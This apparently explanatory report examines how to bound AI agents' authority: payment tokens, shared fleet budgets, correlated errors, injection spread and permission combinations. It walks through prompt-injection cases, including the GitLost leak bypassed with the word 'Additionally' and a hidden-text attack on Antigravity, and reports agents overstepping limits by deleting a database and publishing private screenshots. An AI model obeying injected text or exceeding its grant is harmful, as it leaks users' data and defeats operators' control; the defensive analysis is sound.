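| AP2 | The user | The credential supplier and card network, with the seller checking the order | Version 0.2, with further work at the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body |
| Shared payment token | The agent's side, from the order total | Stripe | A private preview, according to Stripe's documentation |
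| Visa and Mastercard agent tokens | The user | Visa's network for Visa tokens; Mastercard's carry the limit with the payment | In use in Stripe's wallet |
| x402 | The operator or user | The wallet or the operator's software | A foundation is developing standards |

These systems increasingly overlap. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* reports that Stripe's tokens now work with Visa's and Mastercard's, and AP2 has a sample that pays through x402. Agents still made few consumer card purchases in November 2026, so nobody has tested these limits at scale.

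### Who bears a disputed loss?

A spending cap settles some disputes. If a user signed a limit of 40 dollars and the shop charged 60, the record shows that the payment broke her instructions. But the cap doesn't prevent bad purchases within the limit, so she can still lose 38 dollars if the assistant buys coffee she hates.

In *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, the lawyers Wagner and Mushahwar describe a customer who asks an agent for the best deal on running shoes and gets a pair they would never have chosen. The lawyers expect such disputes to depend on whether anyone can prove what the customer authorised. AP2's mandates and receipts provide evidence of what was authorised, but its specification leaves the handling of disputes to others.

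Opinions differ on who should bear the loss when an agent makes a payment its user didn't want. Some bank executives told Mint's reporters that their banks plan to treat authorizing an agent like lending the card to a relative or friend, which would probably leave the loss with the customer. A New York enforcement attorney argued at a banking conference that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Customers' grounds for a dispute also differ between credit and debit cards. In Europe, authenticating a payment generally moves liability for fraud from the merchant to the card's issuer, but Mekkaoui points out in *Chargebacks* that this doesn't resolve disputes with customers who authenticated the payment themselves. Customers whose agents pay in stablecoins may have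 no card issuer to take a dispute to.

American Express has made the clearest promise to cover agents' errors. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the company plans to protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error, if the agent is registered and has sent Amex the customer's authenticated instructions. The instructions can include a merchant and a maximum budget. The framework for recording them came out in October 2026 and had no live integrations at launch. Customers must first try to return the goods where possible, and Amex may reject claims that rest on subjective words such as "best" or "really nice". The woman might therefore get her money back if she had named the brand of coffee, but probably not if she had only asked for something nice.

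## Do limits on each agent still hold when many agents act together?

When each agent has its own spending cap, the total possible loss grows with every agent added. A company that runs n agents and caps each at c dollars has permitted a loss of up to n × c dollars. For example, fifty agents that may each place one $50,000 order can commit $2.5 million without any of them breaking its limit.

How likely that is depends on whether the agents make mistakes together. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the 50 agents places a mistaken 50,000-dollar order on 1% of days, and that the company can afford five such orders a day. If the agents err independently, six or more will place a mistaken order on the same day about once in 250 years. If instead all 50 place one in response to the same misleading market alert, which arrives on 1% of days, the average is still half a mistaken order per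 day, but the company loses 2.5 million dollars three or four times a year.

Agents in a fleet are unlikely to err independently, because they often share a model, instructions, tools and sources of information. Nagaraj and Lee simulated the reserve per agent that would cover recoverable financial losses in 99% of cases. A single agent needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, $153 each is enough, because the agents rarely incur large losses at the same time. If the 256 agents share a base model, they need $782 each. The parameters are illustrative, so the fivefold difference depends on how strongly the simulation links the agents' losses.

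Nagaraj and Lee also prove that a larger fleet can't average away a shared shock. Suppose a shock has probability p and costs M dollars per agent, while unrelated errors cost each agent μ dollars on average. As the fleet grows, the average loss per agent in the worst fraction w of periods approaches

M × p/w + μ,

provided that p is no larger than w. For example, if a 50,000-dollar shock arrives on one day in 1,000 and unrelated errors average 20 dollars a day, the expected loss is 70 dollars per agent per day. In the worst 1% of days, however, it averages 5,020 dollars per agent, however many agents there are.

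### Fifty buyers and one price alert

The purchasing simulation from the previous section tests this problem. It uses random draws, not language models, to determine the fleet's purchases.

In Mohammadi's set-up, each of 50 agents buys for one product line, with its own rate limit and a spending cap of $50,000 per order. The company tolerates $250,000 of unrecoverable exposure in a trading day. In each of 1,000 time steps, an agent normally has a 0.05% chance of proposing a purchase, but a supplier's price alert raises that to 5% for 50 steps. Together, the agents should therefore propose about 125 purchases during those 50 steps and about 24 in the other 950.

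With only individual limits, every purchase went through, and the fleet exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs. A shared budget kept it within the tolerance in every run:

| Agents | Average exposure with individual limits | Average exposure with a shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the tolerance | About 0.48 times the tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 times the tolerance (600,000 dollars) | About 0.48 times |
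| 200 | 9.7 times (2.4 million dollars) | About 0.48 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times (12 million dollars) | About 0.48 times |

The growth in the middle column is built into the simulation, because each new agent adds orders while the tolerance stays at 250,000 dollars. It still shows how an operator can get into trouble by expanding a pilot project, since the same limits that were safe for ten agents were unsafe for fifty.

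The company could instead divide its tolerance equally, giving each of the 50 agents 5,000 dollars of exposure. This would be safe, but an agent with an urgent order couldn't use the allowance of one that had nothing to buy, as it could with a shared budget.

### How the shared budget works

Mohammadi calls this shared limit an irreversibility budget. Each action reduces the budget by its residual loss, so a cancelled draft order uses almost none of it, while a final transfer may reduce it by the transfer's full value.

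In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of a purchase's price on average, so it loses 25%. To allow for a bad case, the software charges the budget for the 95th percentile of the loss left after recovery, which is 52% of the price. A 15,000-dollar purchase therefore uses 7,800 dollars of the budget, although the average loss is only 3,750 dollars. The table shows 0.48 because actual losses average 25/52 of the amount charged when the budget is fully used.

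The software checks each charge against separate ledgers for the agent, its workflow and the tenant (the company that owns the fleet). Suppose the agent has 20,000 dollars left, the workflow 12,000 and the company 6,000. The 7,800-dollar charge fits the first two ledgers but not the third, so the software refuses the purchase. If all three had room, it would reserve the amount in all of them at once, as with the single-agent reservations described earlier.

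The software identifies each action's type from the tool and the request, so the agent doesn't choose the type or how much the action counts against the shared budget. An unrecognised action counts at the highest rate that could apply. The shared budget also limits what an attacker gains by splitting a payment. In one test, colluding agents divided a 1.5-million-dollar transfer into pieces below the individual cap. The individual limits let all of it through, while the shared budget let through 459,000 dollars. Also limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced that to 200,000 dollars.

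Charging by residual loss also allows more work to be done. With a mix of refundable and final actions, the fleet completed 1.8 times as much business by value as under a cap on face value. The ratio fell to 1.2 when the types of action were more alike.

### How the shared budget fails

The budget is only as good as its prices. In the main test, the simulation draws its losses from the same distribution that the software uses to set its charges, so the prices are right by construction. A real company would have to estimate them. Mohammadi also tested what happens when they are wrong:

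| Fault | Runs in which losses exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Charges are half what they should be | 32% |
| Colluding agents' final transfers are labelled refundable | 77% |
| Recovery falls from 75% to 25% during the rush | 59% |
| The same fall in recovery, with charges raised five steps late | 39% |

Mislabelling makes theft possible again, and about 1 million dollars leaves the company. A fall in the amount recovered through resale is harder to prevent because it can happen without an attacker or a faulty label. Suppose the agents all buy the same component during a price spike, and the company later tries to resell the surplus. The resale price may fall because every other buyer is selling too. Each charge was reasonable for one purchase on an ordinary day, but the purchases all lose value at the same time, and the ledger still shows the company within its limit.

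Raising the charges during the rush helps only if the software detects it very quickly. A delay of ten steps in a 50-step rush was as bad as not detecting it at all. By then, the fleet had presumably used much of its budget at the old prices.

Charging too much is safer but can block most purchases. When the charges were four times too high, the fleet completed only 5% of the proposed purchases by value. Even with correct charges, the budget refused most of the rush and then delayed routine orders, as the previous section described. Some of the refused orders might have been good, and the simulation doesn't estimate what the company loses by missing them.

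One faulty workflow can also use up the budget that all the workflows share. In another test, this left a second workflow with 48% of its normal throughput. Limiting the faulty workflow to 60% of the budget raised that to 89%. An attacker could use up the budget deliberately, or wait for it to refill before making more transfers. When a simulated attack spread its transfers over three budget periods, 72% of them went through.

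### Why a circuit breaker reacts too late

The fleet-wide circuit breaker from the previous section doesn't need prices, but it stops the agents only after losses have occurred. The overrun is roughly the fleet's rate of loss multiplied by the delay in the data, so a breaker that works for a small fleet may be useless for a large one. During the rush, 50 agents propose 2.5 purchases per step and would lose about $9,400 per step at the median price and average recovery. A thousand agents would lose about $190,000 per step, so even a two-step delay could cost more than the company's whole tolerance.

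The breaker could still be a good backup for a shared budget because the two fail for different reasons. If recovery collapses, the ledger keeps using the old prices, while the breaker responds to actual losses. But the breaker works only if the losses appear soon enough, and the company may not learn what surplus stock is worth until weeks after buying it.

### Do real agents act together?

Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, τ-bench and AgentDojo, to see whether real agents behave like the simulated ones. About 22% of the tool calls affected something outside the agent, for example by paying, deleting or sending. Across repeated attempts at 165 τ-bench tasks, the task largely determined which kind of outside action an agent took, far more than chance would explain.

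Two agents that receive the same refund request ought to take the same action, so their agreement doesn't show that 50 agents with different jobs would all respond to the same price alert.

The AgentDojo runs come closer to that situation, because agents with different tasks met the same planted instruction. Across 35 such instructions, an average of 84% of the agents took the same kind of outside action, and the lowest figure was 48%. But the action categories are broad. "Send", for instance, could cover both an attacker's message and one the user wanted, so the 84% may include some ordinary work and doesn't measure the share of agents that an attacker controlled.

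Using models from several companies may not make agents' errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On another with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. Replacing an old mixture of models with better ones may therefore make the fleet's errors more alike.

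*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some questions may have leaked into the models' training data, which could distort the figures.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such agreement depends on what it is compared with. If some questions are hard for everybody, even unrelated models will tend to fail on the same ones. This matters when judging whether the models are unusually similar, but much less for an operator's losses, because fifty agents that misread a confusing invoice cost the same whether they share a flaw or the invoice would confuse anyone.

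Mixing models can even make matters worse when agents compete for something scarce, such as places at a charging station. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) gave seven very small language models a shared resource with room for one to six of them. When there was room for fewer than about half, a mixture of models that learned from experience overloaded the resource more often than a baseline of independent coin flips. Johnson recommends identical cheap software in such cases, but the baseline seems to have done well because its choices were random and matched to the capacity. Identical models that all reasoned to the same choice would not have that advantage.

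Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran a similar test with three or four agents. Larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, while agents choosing at random with suitable probabilities would have done so in 26–31%. The comparison between large and small models didn't control for every difference between runs. Mori and Johnson suggest letting a model do the high-level reasoning and adding randomness when the software carries out its decision. This could keep a thousand agents from contacting a service in the same second. It wouldn't reduce their spending, because they would still place the same number of orders.

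Sometimes the agents belong to different operators, so no single company's budget covers them all. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) mentions crawlers that competed to download training data from small code-hosting sites, and whose combined traffic took some of the sites down. Even with a low rate limit on each crawler, enough of them would still overload a site, so the site needs its own limit on total traffic.

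### When one agent's failure spreads

Agents can also fail together because one passes a problem to the next, for example by writing a planted instruction into a file that others read. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, each agent connects to c others on average, and a compromise crosses each connection with probability q. If c × q is below 1, an outbreak normally dies out after a few agents. Above 1, it can reach a fraction S of a large fleet, where

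S = 1 − e^(−cqS).

If each agent connects to eight others (c = 8) and a compromise has a 25% chance of crossing each connection (q = 0.25), c × q is 2 and an outbreak can reach about 80% of the fleet. Reducing that chance to 10% lowers c × q to 0.8, which is low enough to prevent a large outbreak. With the chance still at 25%, splitting the fleet into four isolated groups would limit the outbreak to about 20% of all agents.

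The 20% limit assumes that the outbreak begins in one place. An attacker who plants the instruction in all four groups can still reach 80%. The model also assumes random connections, but a real company may have one document that every agent consults. An attacker who compromised that document could spread the instruction much faster.

### Permissions that are dangerous only in combination

Permissions can combine across agents in a similar way to spending. Suppose a company splits the work of the GitHub agent from the earlier demonstration between two agents. One can read the private repositories but can't publish, while the other can publish but can't read the repositories. If the first agent writes its notes in a file that the second reads, private data can still leave the company. Checking each agent's credential separately would not reveal this risk.

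Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to search for such combinations before deployment. The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. It keeps the arrow only if their permissions are far enough apart in the organisation, measured by

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1).

Here D is the depth of the smallest part of the organisation that contains both resources, and F is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. For example, finance and engineering might both belong to an operations division one level below the top. If F is 1.75, the distance between their resources is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22.

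The method then follows the arrows, including routes through other agents, and flags three patterns:

- An agent can influence another agent and also approve that agent's access.
- An agent can influence whoever approves its own access.
- A chain of influence brings together access to areas that the company wants to keep apart.

Parisel describes an invented company with ten agents. One agent requests access to a release and writes the evidence for the review. Another reads that evidence and decides whether to approve the access. Both agents' permissions are within the limit set for an individual agent, yet the first can influence the decision about its own access.

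The result depends heavily on the minimum distance at which the method keeps an arrow. Parisel sets this threshold at 0.21875, exactly the distance for the reviewing pair. Raising it slightly would remove the warning without making the company any safer. With a lower threshold, the method would find more combinations, many of which might be harmless.

Parisel has not tested the method on a real organisation or measured how many of its warnings are correct. The method is a static analysis of what the agents' permissions allow, so it doesn't consider the order of events or how quickly somebody can revoke access. It also assigns zero distance between reading a file and deleting it. The computation is manageable, since 100 agents with 50 permissions each require at most about 25 million comparisons. It is harder for people to list every resource, approval rule and forbidden combination, and to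 keep the list current.

Harmless pieces of information can also reveal sensitive data when combined. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows mathematically that limiting what each agent in a sequence reveals about its own sensitive data does not equally limit what the whole sequence reveals.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, showed a similar problem in 119 invented scenarios. One agent might match customer numbers to names, another match them to purchases, and a third hold insurance claims. An attacker who questioned all three could work out that a named customer was worried about his heart. When the agents only reasoned step by step about each question, the attacker succeeded in more than 60% of the sensitive cases. The attacker started with a correct plan of what to ask, so a real attacker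 might succeed less often.

Patil and colleagues then tried two defences. In one, each agent considered what the questioner might be trying to learn. In the other, the agents pooled their records of earlier questions and answers, and any of them could veto a reply.

| Defence | Sensitive questions blocked | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent considers the questioner's aims | 89–97% | 53–62% |
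| Agents pool their records and vote | 86–90% | 66–70% |

Pooling the records didn't block more attacks, but it let more legitimate work through. It also creates a new risk. The pooled record contains the agents' answers, so an attacker who gained control of one agent could read what the others had already disclosed.

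## What harm remains possible inside a narrow grant?

Suppose the refund company gives its agent a short-lived token for one payment account, a limit of 200 dollars per refund and a share of a budget that covers all the company's agents. The agent can still refund the wrong customer or leak an address it was allowed to read. Two of its permissions may be harmless separately but dangerous together. It may also have access that nobody meant to give it.

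### A permitted action can be wrong

Two customers named Green each buy a kettle, and one of them sends hers back. The agent opens the other Green's order and refunds 35 dollars to the card used to pay for it. The amount and the card match that order and the refund is within budget, so every check passes. The company has refunded the wrong customer and still owes 35 dollars to the one who returned her kettle.

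Small mistakes may never reach a limit. If a company refunds 900 dollars a day and 2% of that goes to the wrong customers, it loses 18 dollars a day, or 6,570 dollars a year. An employee who reviews the refunds sees ordinary amounts on ordinary orders. To find the mistakes, somebody would have to compare the refunds with the warehouse's record of returned goods.

A permitted payment can also create an obligation. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security teams, describes a hypothetical invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep processing invoices. The company may permit the vendor and the amount, but a renewal is a new contract, and signing contracts was not part of the agent's task. OpenAI expects that an employee would recognise the new commitment and ask someone, and that conventional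 software would stop because its rules don't cover renewals. An agent, however, may infer that renewing the subscription helps with its task.

A spending cap that allows an agent to pay a 300-dollar invoice also allows it to renew a 300-dollar contract. A payment system that requires an approved invoice number could block the renewal, which wouldn't have one.

Some permissions also cover very different actions. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) points out that MCP has no way to limit a user's consent to particular parameters of a tool. If one file tool can both list and delete files, a user who consents to listing may also have consented to deletion.

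### Reading can be enough

An agent with read-only access to customer records can't change them, but it can disclose them. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, with a person approving each reply before it goes out. The approval may stop a bad reply, but the agent has already read the record and may be able to disclose its contents by another permitted route.

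Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, notes that any tool that can make a web request can send data out, even if it only loads an image or offers the user a link. An agent that can read customer records and look things up on the web can therefore send those records to a stranger. Its operator may overlook this risk because both permissions seem to be read-only.

Rate limits can help contain data exposure, as they do spending. Suppose a support agent handles one complaint at a time, but its credential covers 40,000 customer records and the service returns 100 records per request. At two requests a second, the agent could read every record in 200 seconds. With a limit of 30 records an hour, it would need nearly eight weeks, and somebody would probably notice before then. But the limit wouldn't protect a customer whose medical complaint was among the first 30 records read.

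How much an operator can recover depends on what leaked. In a 2025 demonstration that Willison describes, PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny type on a web page that offered an integration guide. Google's coding tool Antigravity read the page, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them to a malicious site. A user can replace stolen credentials, perhaps before the thief uses them, but can't make the stolen code secret again.

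### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Antigravity had three things that Willison, who also coined the term "prompt injection", calls the lethal trifecta:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

An agent that can access private data, read text from strangers and send data out may follow a stranger's instruction to find the private data and send it to them. This attack fails if any one of the three is missing. Willison adds that vendors usually fix such attacks in their own products by closing the route the data took, but can't protect a user who combines tools from several sources. A single tool can supply more than one of the three. Access to a mailbox, for example, provides both private data and text from anyone who knows the address.

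Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three shouldn't work autonomously and needs, at minimum, a person's approval or another reliable check.

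Meta's last property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes as well as communication. An injected instruction to delete a company's database would leak nothing, so it falls outside the trifecta but under the Rule of Two.

Meta describes three ways to apply the rule to an email assistant, each of which limits the assistant differently. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment without real data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An assistant that reads mail only from trusted senders may still read a stranger's message if one of those senders forwards it.

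### The GitHub Agentic Workflows finding

In July 2026, Noma Security published an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that lets teams write automated jobs in ordinary language for an AI agent to carry out. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when somebody assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and text and replied with a comment. It also had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

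These permissions were narrower than those of the agent in Invariant Labs' demonstration, whose token could write to every repository. The workflow that Levi describes needed only to read and to comment, but the combination was enough for a leak:

1. The researchers opened an issue in a public repository. It looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer.
2. An automation assigned the issue, which started the workflow.
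3. The agent fetched a README file, which usually introduces a project, from the public repository and another from a private one.
4. It posted the contents of both as a public comment.

An attacker would not have needed an account in the organisation or any programming skill. GitHub had guardrails against this kind of leak, but Levi tried variations of the request and got past them by adding the word "Additionally". Every version would have failed if the token had not had access to the private repository.

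The published evidence comes from repositories under the name of Noma, which sells access controls for agents, and it doesn't show how many organisations run workflows with such broad read access. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) calls the workflow misconfigured, while Levi calls the problem a critical vulnerability in GitHub's feature. Both descriptions seem fair, because the operator chose what the agent could read, but no configuration could have made the model immune to the issue's text.

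The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that the flaw has no code fix. Noma proposed that GitHub's documentation warn teams about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added the warning.

The workflow had all three properties in Meta's rule. Restricting the agent to the repository where the issue appeared would have removed its access to the private data. If the agent needed the other repositories to write a useful answer, a person could have approved each comment instead.

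### Why the history of a session matters

A check of an agent's current permissions can miss a dangerous combination. Suppose the woman with the accountant asks her assistant about her tax return, and then about something on the web:

| Time | What happens | Current access | What the session has had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The assistant reads her tax return | Private files | Private data |
| 10:05 | It gives up access to her files | None | Private data |
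| 10:10 | It opens a stranger's web page | The web | Private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out |

At 10:10 the assistant can no longer open the tax return, but the contents are still in its working memory. An instruction on the web page could get it to send her income to the stranger, and no single row under "current access" shows this risk.

Meta therefore applies its rule to a session, which ends when the agent starts again with an empty context. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which the software that issues credentials records every property a session has acquired. Sub-agents inherit this record, and an agent can't clear it by asking for a new session. The record is only approximate, because it can't track data the agent passes to an unrelated program. It also relies on saved memory being erased when the session ends. If the assistant keeps notes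 about its user from one day to the next, an apparently new session may begin with private data already in it.

Meta allows some changes to an agent's capabilities within a session. For example, an agent could research a question on the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Text from the web might still mislead the agent about what it finds in those systems, but the agent couldn't send the results out. If the operator restored communication later in the session, a leak would become possible.

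### What these rules block, and what they miss

The Rule of Two would interrupt a lot of ordinary work. When the woman asks her assistant to find an invoice and send it to her accountant, the assistant reads mail from strangers, has access to private messages and sends an email. Meta's rule would allow this if she approved it, or if the assistant could send only to a fixed list of recipients that included the accountant. But an assistant that answers new customers by itself can't have such a list.

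Coding agents face a similar problem when they read public bug reports, look at private code and publish a fix. When private code has to go into a public project, Parkinson and colleagues suggest a trusted step that cleans the code and hands it to a separate session, as an alternative to a special exception. A new session doesn't help if it has to read the same private code.

Meta acknowledges that the rule will suit some popular uses badly, such as background processes, where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. One example is an agent that repairs a website at three in the morning. Meta hopes other models may eventually supervise such agents.

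An agent can also satisfy the Rule of Two and still do great damage. Nothing in Crane's account suggests that the PocketOS agent had read a stranger's instructions, so it may have had only two of the three properties when it deleted the database. Meta designed the rule to prevent the worst results of prompt injection. It says the rule doesn't cover agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges, and describes it as a supplement to least privilege.

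### When an agent has more authority than its grant

An agent's effective authority, meaning the permissions it actually has, can include permissions its operator did not declare. An issuer of credentials can list the declared permissions from its own records, but the agent's actual permissions may depend on credentials the issuer has no record of. Parkinson and colleagues treat measuring the gap between declared and actual permissions as an open research problem.

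The PocketOS agent got its extra authority from a token in an unrelated file. Connectors are another common source of extra authority. The service behind a connector usually receives only the connector's credentials, which don't show which agent made a request or why. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* analysed 6,137 connectors and found that 2,846 of them (46.4%) lacked authorization or let one caller inherit it from another. Among connectors for developers, the share was 52%.

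A connector that remembers one user's approval is much less dangerous on a laptop with a single agent than on a server that many agents can reach, so the 46.4% figure is not the share of connectors that strangers could take over. The researchers also checked 87 popular MCP projects and found that eight had authentication faults that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

Combining many tools in one connector makes such a fault worse because, as *AI Identity* (2026) points out, anyone who compromises the connector gets the permissions of every tool in it. Updates can also widen access, since a read-only connector may later gain the ability to write. OpenAI recommends blocking new actions until the connector's owner has reviewed them.

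The operator's limits may also fail to cover an account that the agent can use. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports on a Glow Labs investigation of agents that had to show reviewers that user interface changes worked. GitHub accepts image uploads for such reviews only through a browser, but the agents worked from a command line, so some published the screenshots in public repositories instead.

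Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations. In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent created a public repository in a developer's personal GitHub account and posted a utility company's billing records there. The security team didn't notice because the agent ran on the developer's laptop, outside the manufacturer's GitHub organisation.

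No attacker was involved, and the agents seem to have been trying to do what developers asked. When Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and Opus 5 on a version of Minesweeper, the agent couldn't attach its screenshots to the private repository's review, so it created a public repository for them. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved this approach as a reusable skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings. Glow Labs didn't name the organisations, so outsiders can't easily check its count.

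Narrowing the company's GitHub token would not have stopped an agent that used a personal account. A network rule that allowed only GitHub might not have stopped it either, because public and private repositories are on the same site. The company would have had to keep the personal account's credentials out of the agent's environment. It could also have given agents a private place to put screenshots. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work push users toward less governed alternatives, and these agents found one without being told to.

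### Do limits give false assurance?

One could argue that limits are dangerous because an operator who trusts them will stop looking for the harm they don't prevent. A company that sees "read-only" or "at most 200 dollars" on a settings page may review the agent's actions less, connect it to more data and give it more work.

The refund example shows when this matters. With 10 misjudgements in a million requests, the expected loss was 5 million dollars under the broad grant and 2,000 dollars under the narrow one. Now suppose that in 1 misjudgement out of 100, the agent finds a forgotten credential for the main payment account and loses 500,000 dollars. The expected loss under the narrow grant becomes

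10 × (0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × 500,000) = 51,980 dollars.

The limit still removes about 99% of the expected loss, which is a strong reason to have it. But the company believes it risks $2,000, and the true figure is 26 times higher. The worst single misjudgement still costs $500,000, because the limit makes a loss of that size rarer but doesn't prevent it.

If the company trusted its own figure and gave the agent 100 times as many requests, its expected loss would rise to about $5.2 million, slightly more than under the original broad grant. The company would get 100 times as much work done, but it would not know it had accepted that risk.

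The objection is a good reason to distrust the company's estimate, but it doesn't justify removing the limit. Without the limit, each ordinary misjudgement would cost 500,000 dollars instead of 200. Finding and deleting the forgotten credential would save about 50,000 dollars per million requests and make the company's estimate correct.

A limit that fully covers one kind of loss is still worth having when it does nothing about another. If the refund company's budget covers every way the agent can pay, it caps the total the agent can pay out, even though the agent can still leak customers' addresses. The company makes a mistake only if it treats the cap on payments as a cap on all harm.

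### Remedies for the remaining harms

Narrowing an agent's access further eventually stops it from doing its job. An agent that handles refunds has to be able to pay them, and some of those payments will be mistakes. The best remedy then depends on whether anyone can reverse the harm:

| Remaining harm | Remedy | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A mistaken deletion or overwrite | Delayed deletion, and backups that the agent can't delete | Somebody has to notice in time |
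| A payment to the wrong person | A short hold before money leaves, and a comparison with other records | Delays correct payments too |
| A new contract or an irreversible transfer | Approval of that single act | The approver may not read it |
| A leak of private data | Fewer records within reach, and approval before the agent opens sensitive ones | Nothing brings the data back |
| A dangerous combination of permissions | Separate sessions, with a check on what passes between them | Blocks some legitimate work |
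| Access outside the grant | An isolated environment and a search for stray credentials | The search may miss one |

Approval meant to prevent a leak has to come before the agent opens a confidential file. Once the agent has read the file, every later message or web request is a possible leak, and a person would have to judge all of them. Asking once beforehand is much less work.

OpenAI suggests assessing an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing it can finish before another person or system has to make an independent decision. An operator can use this to decide where to require approval. If the most an invoice agent can do alone is pay 200 dollars to a known supplier, the operator may not need to approve each payment, but adding a new supplier or signing a contract should probably require approval.

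Keeping approvals rare matters because people approve so many dangerous requests, as Anthropic's experiment showed, but the content of each request matters too. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination instead of just the name of a familiar service. Parkinson and colleagues add that the explanation should come from facts the credential issuer holds, because an attacker may control the agent's account of what it is doing. In the GitHub case, a person is much more likely to refuse a request to "publish text from a private repository where anyone can read it" than one to "post a comment", which sounds harmless.
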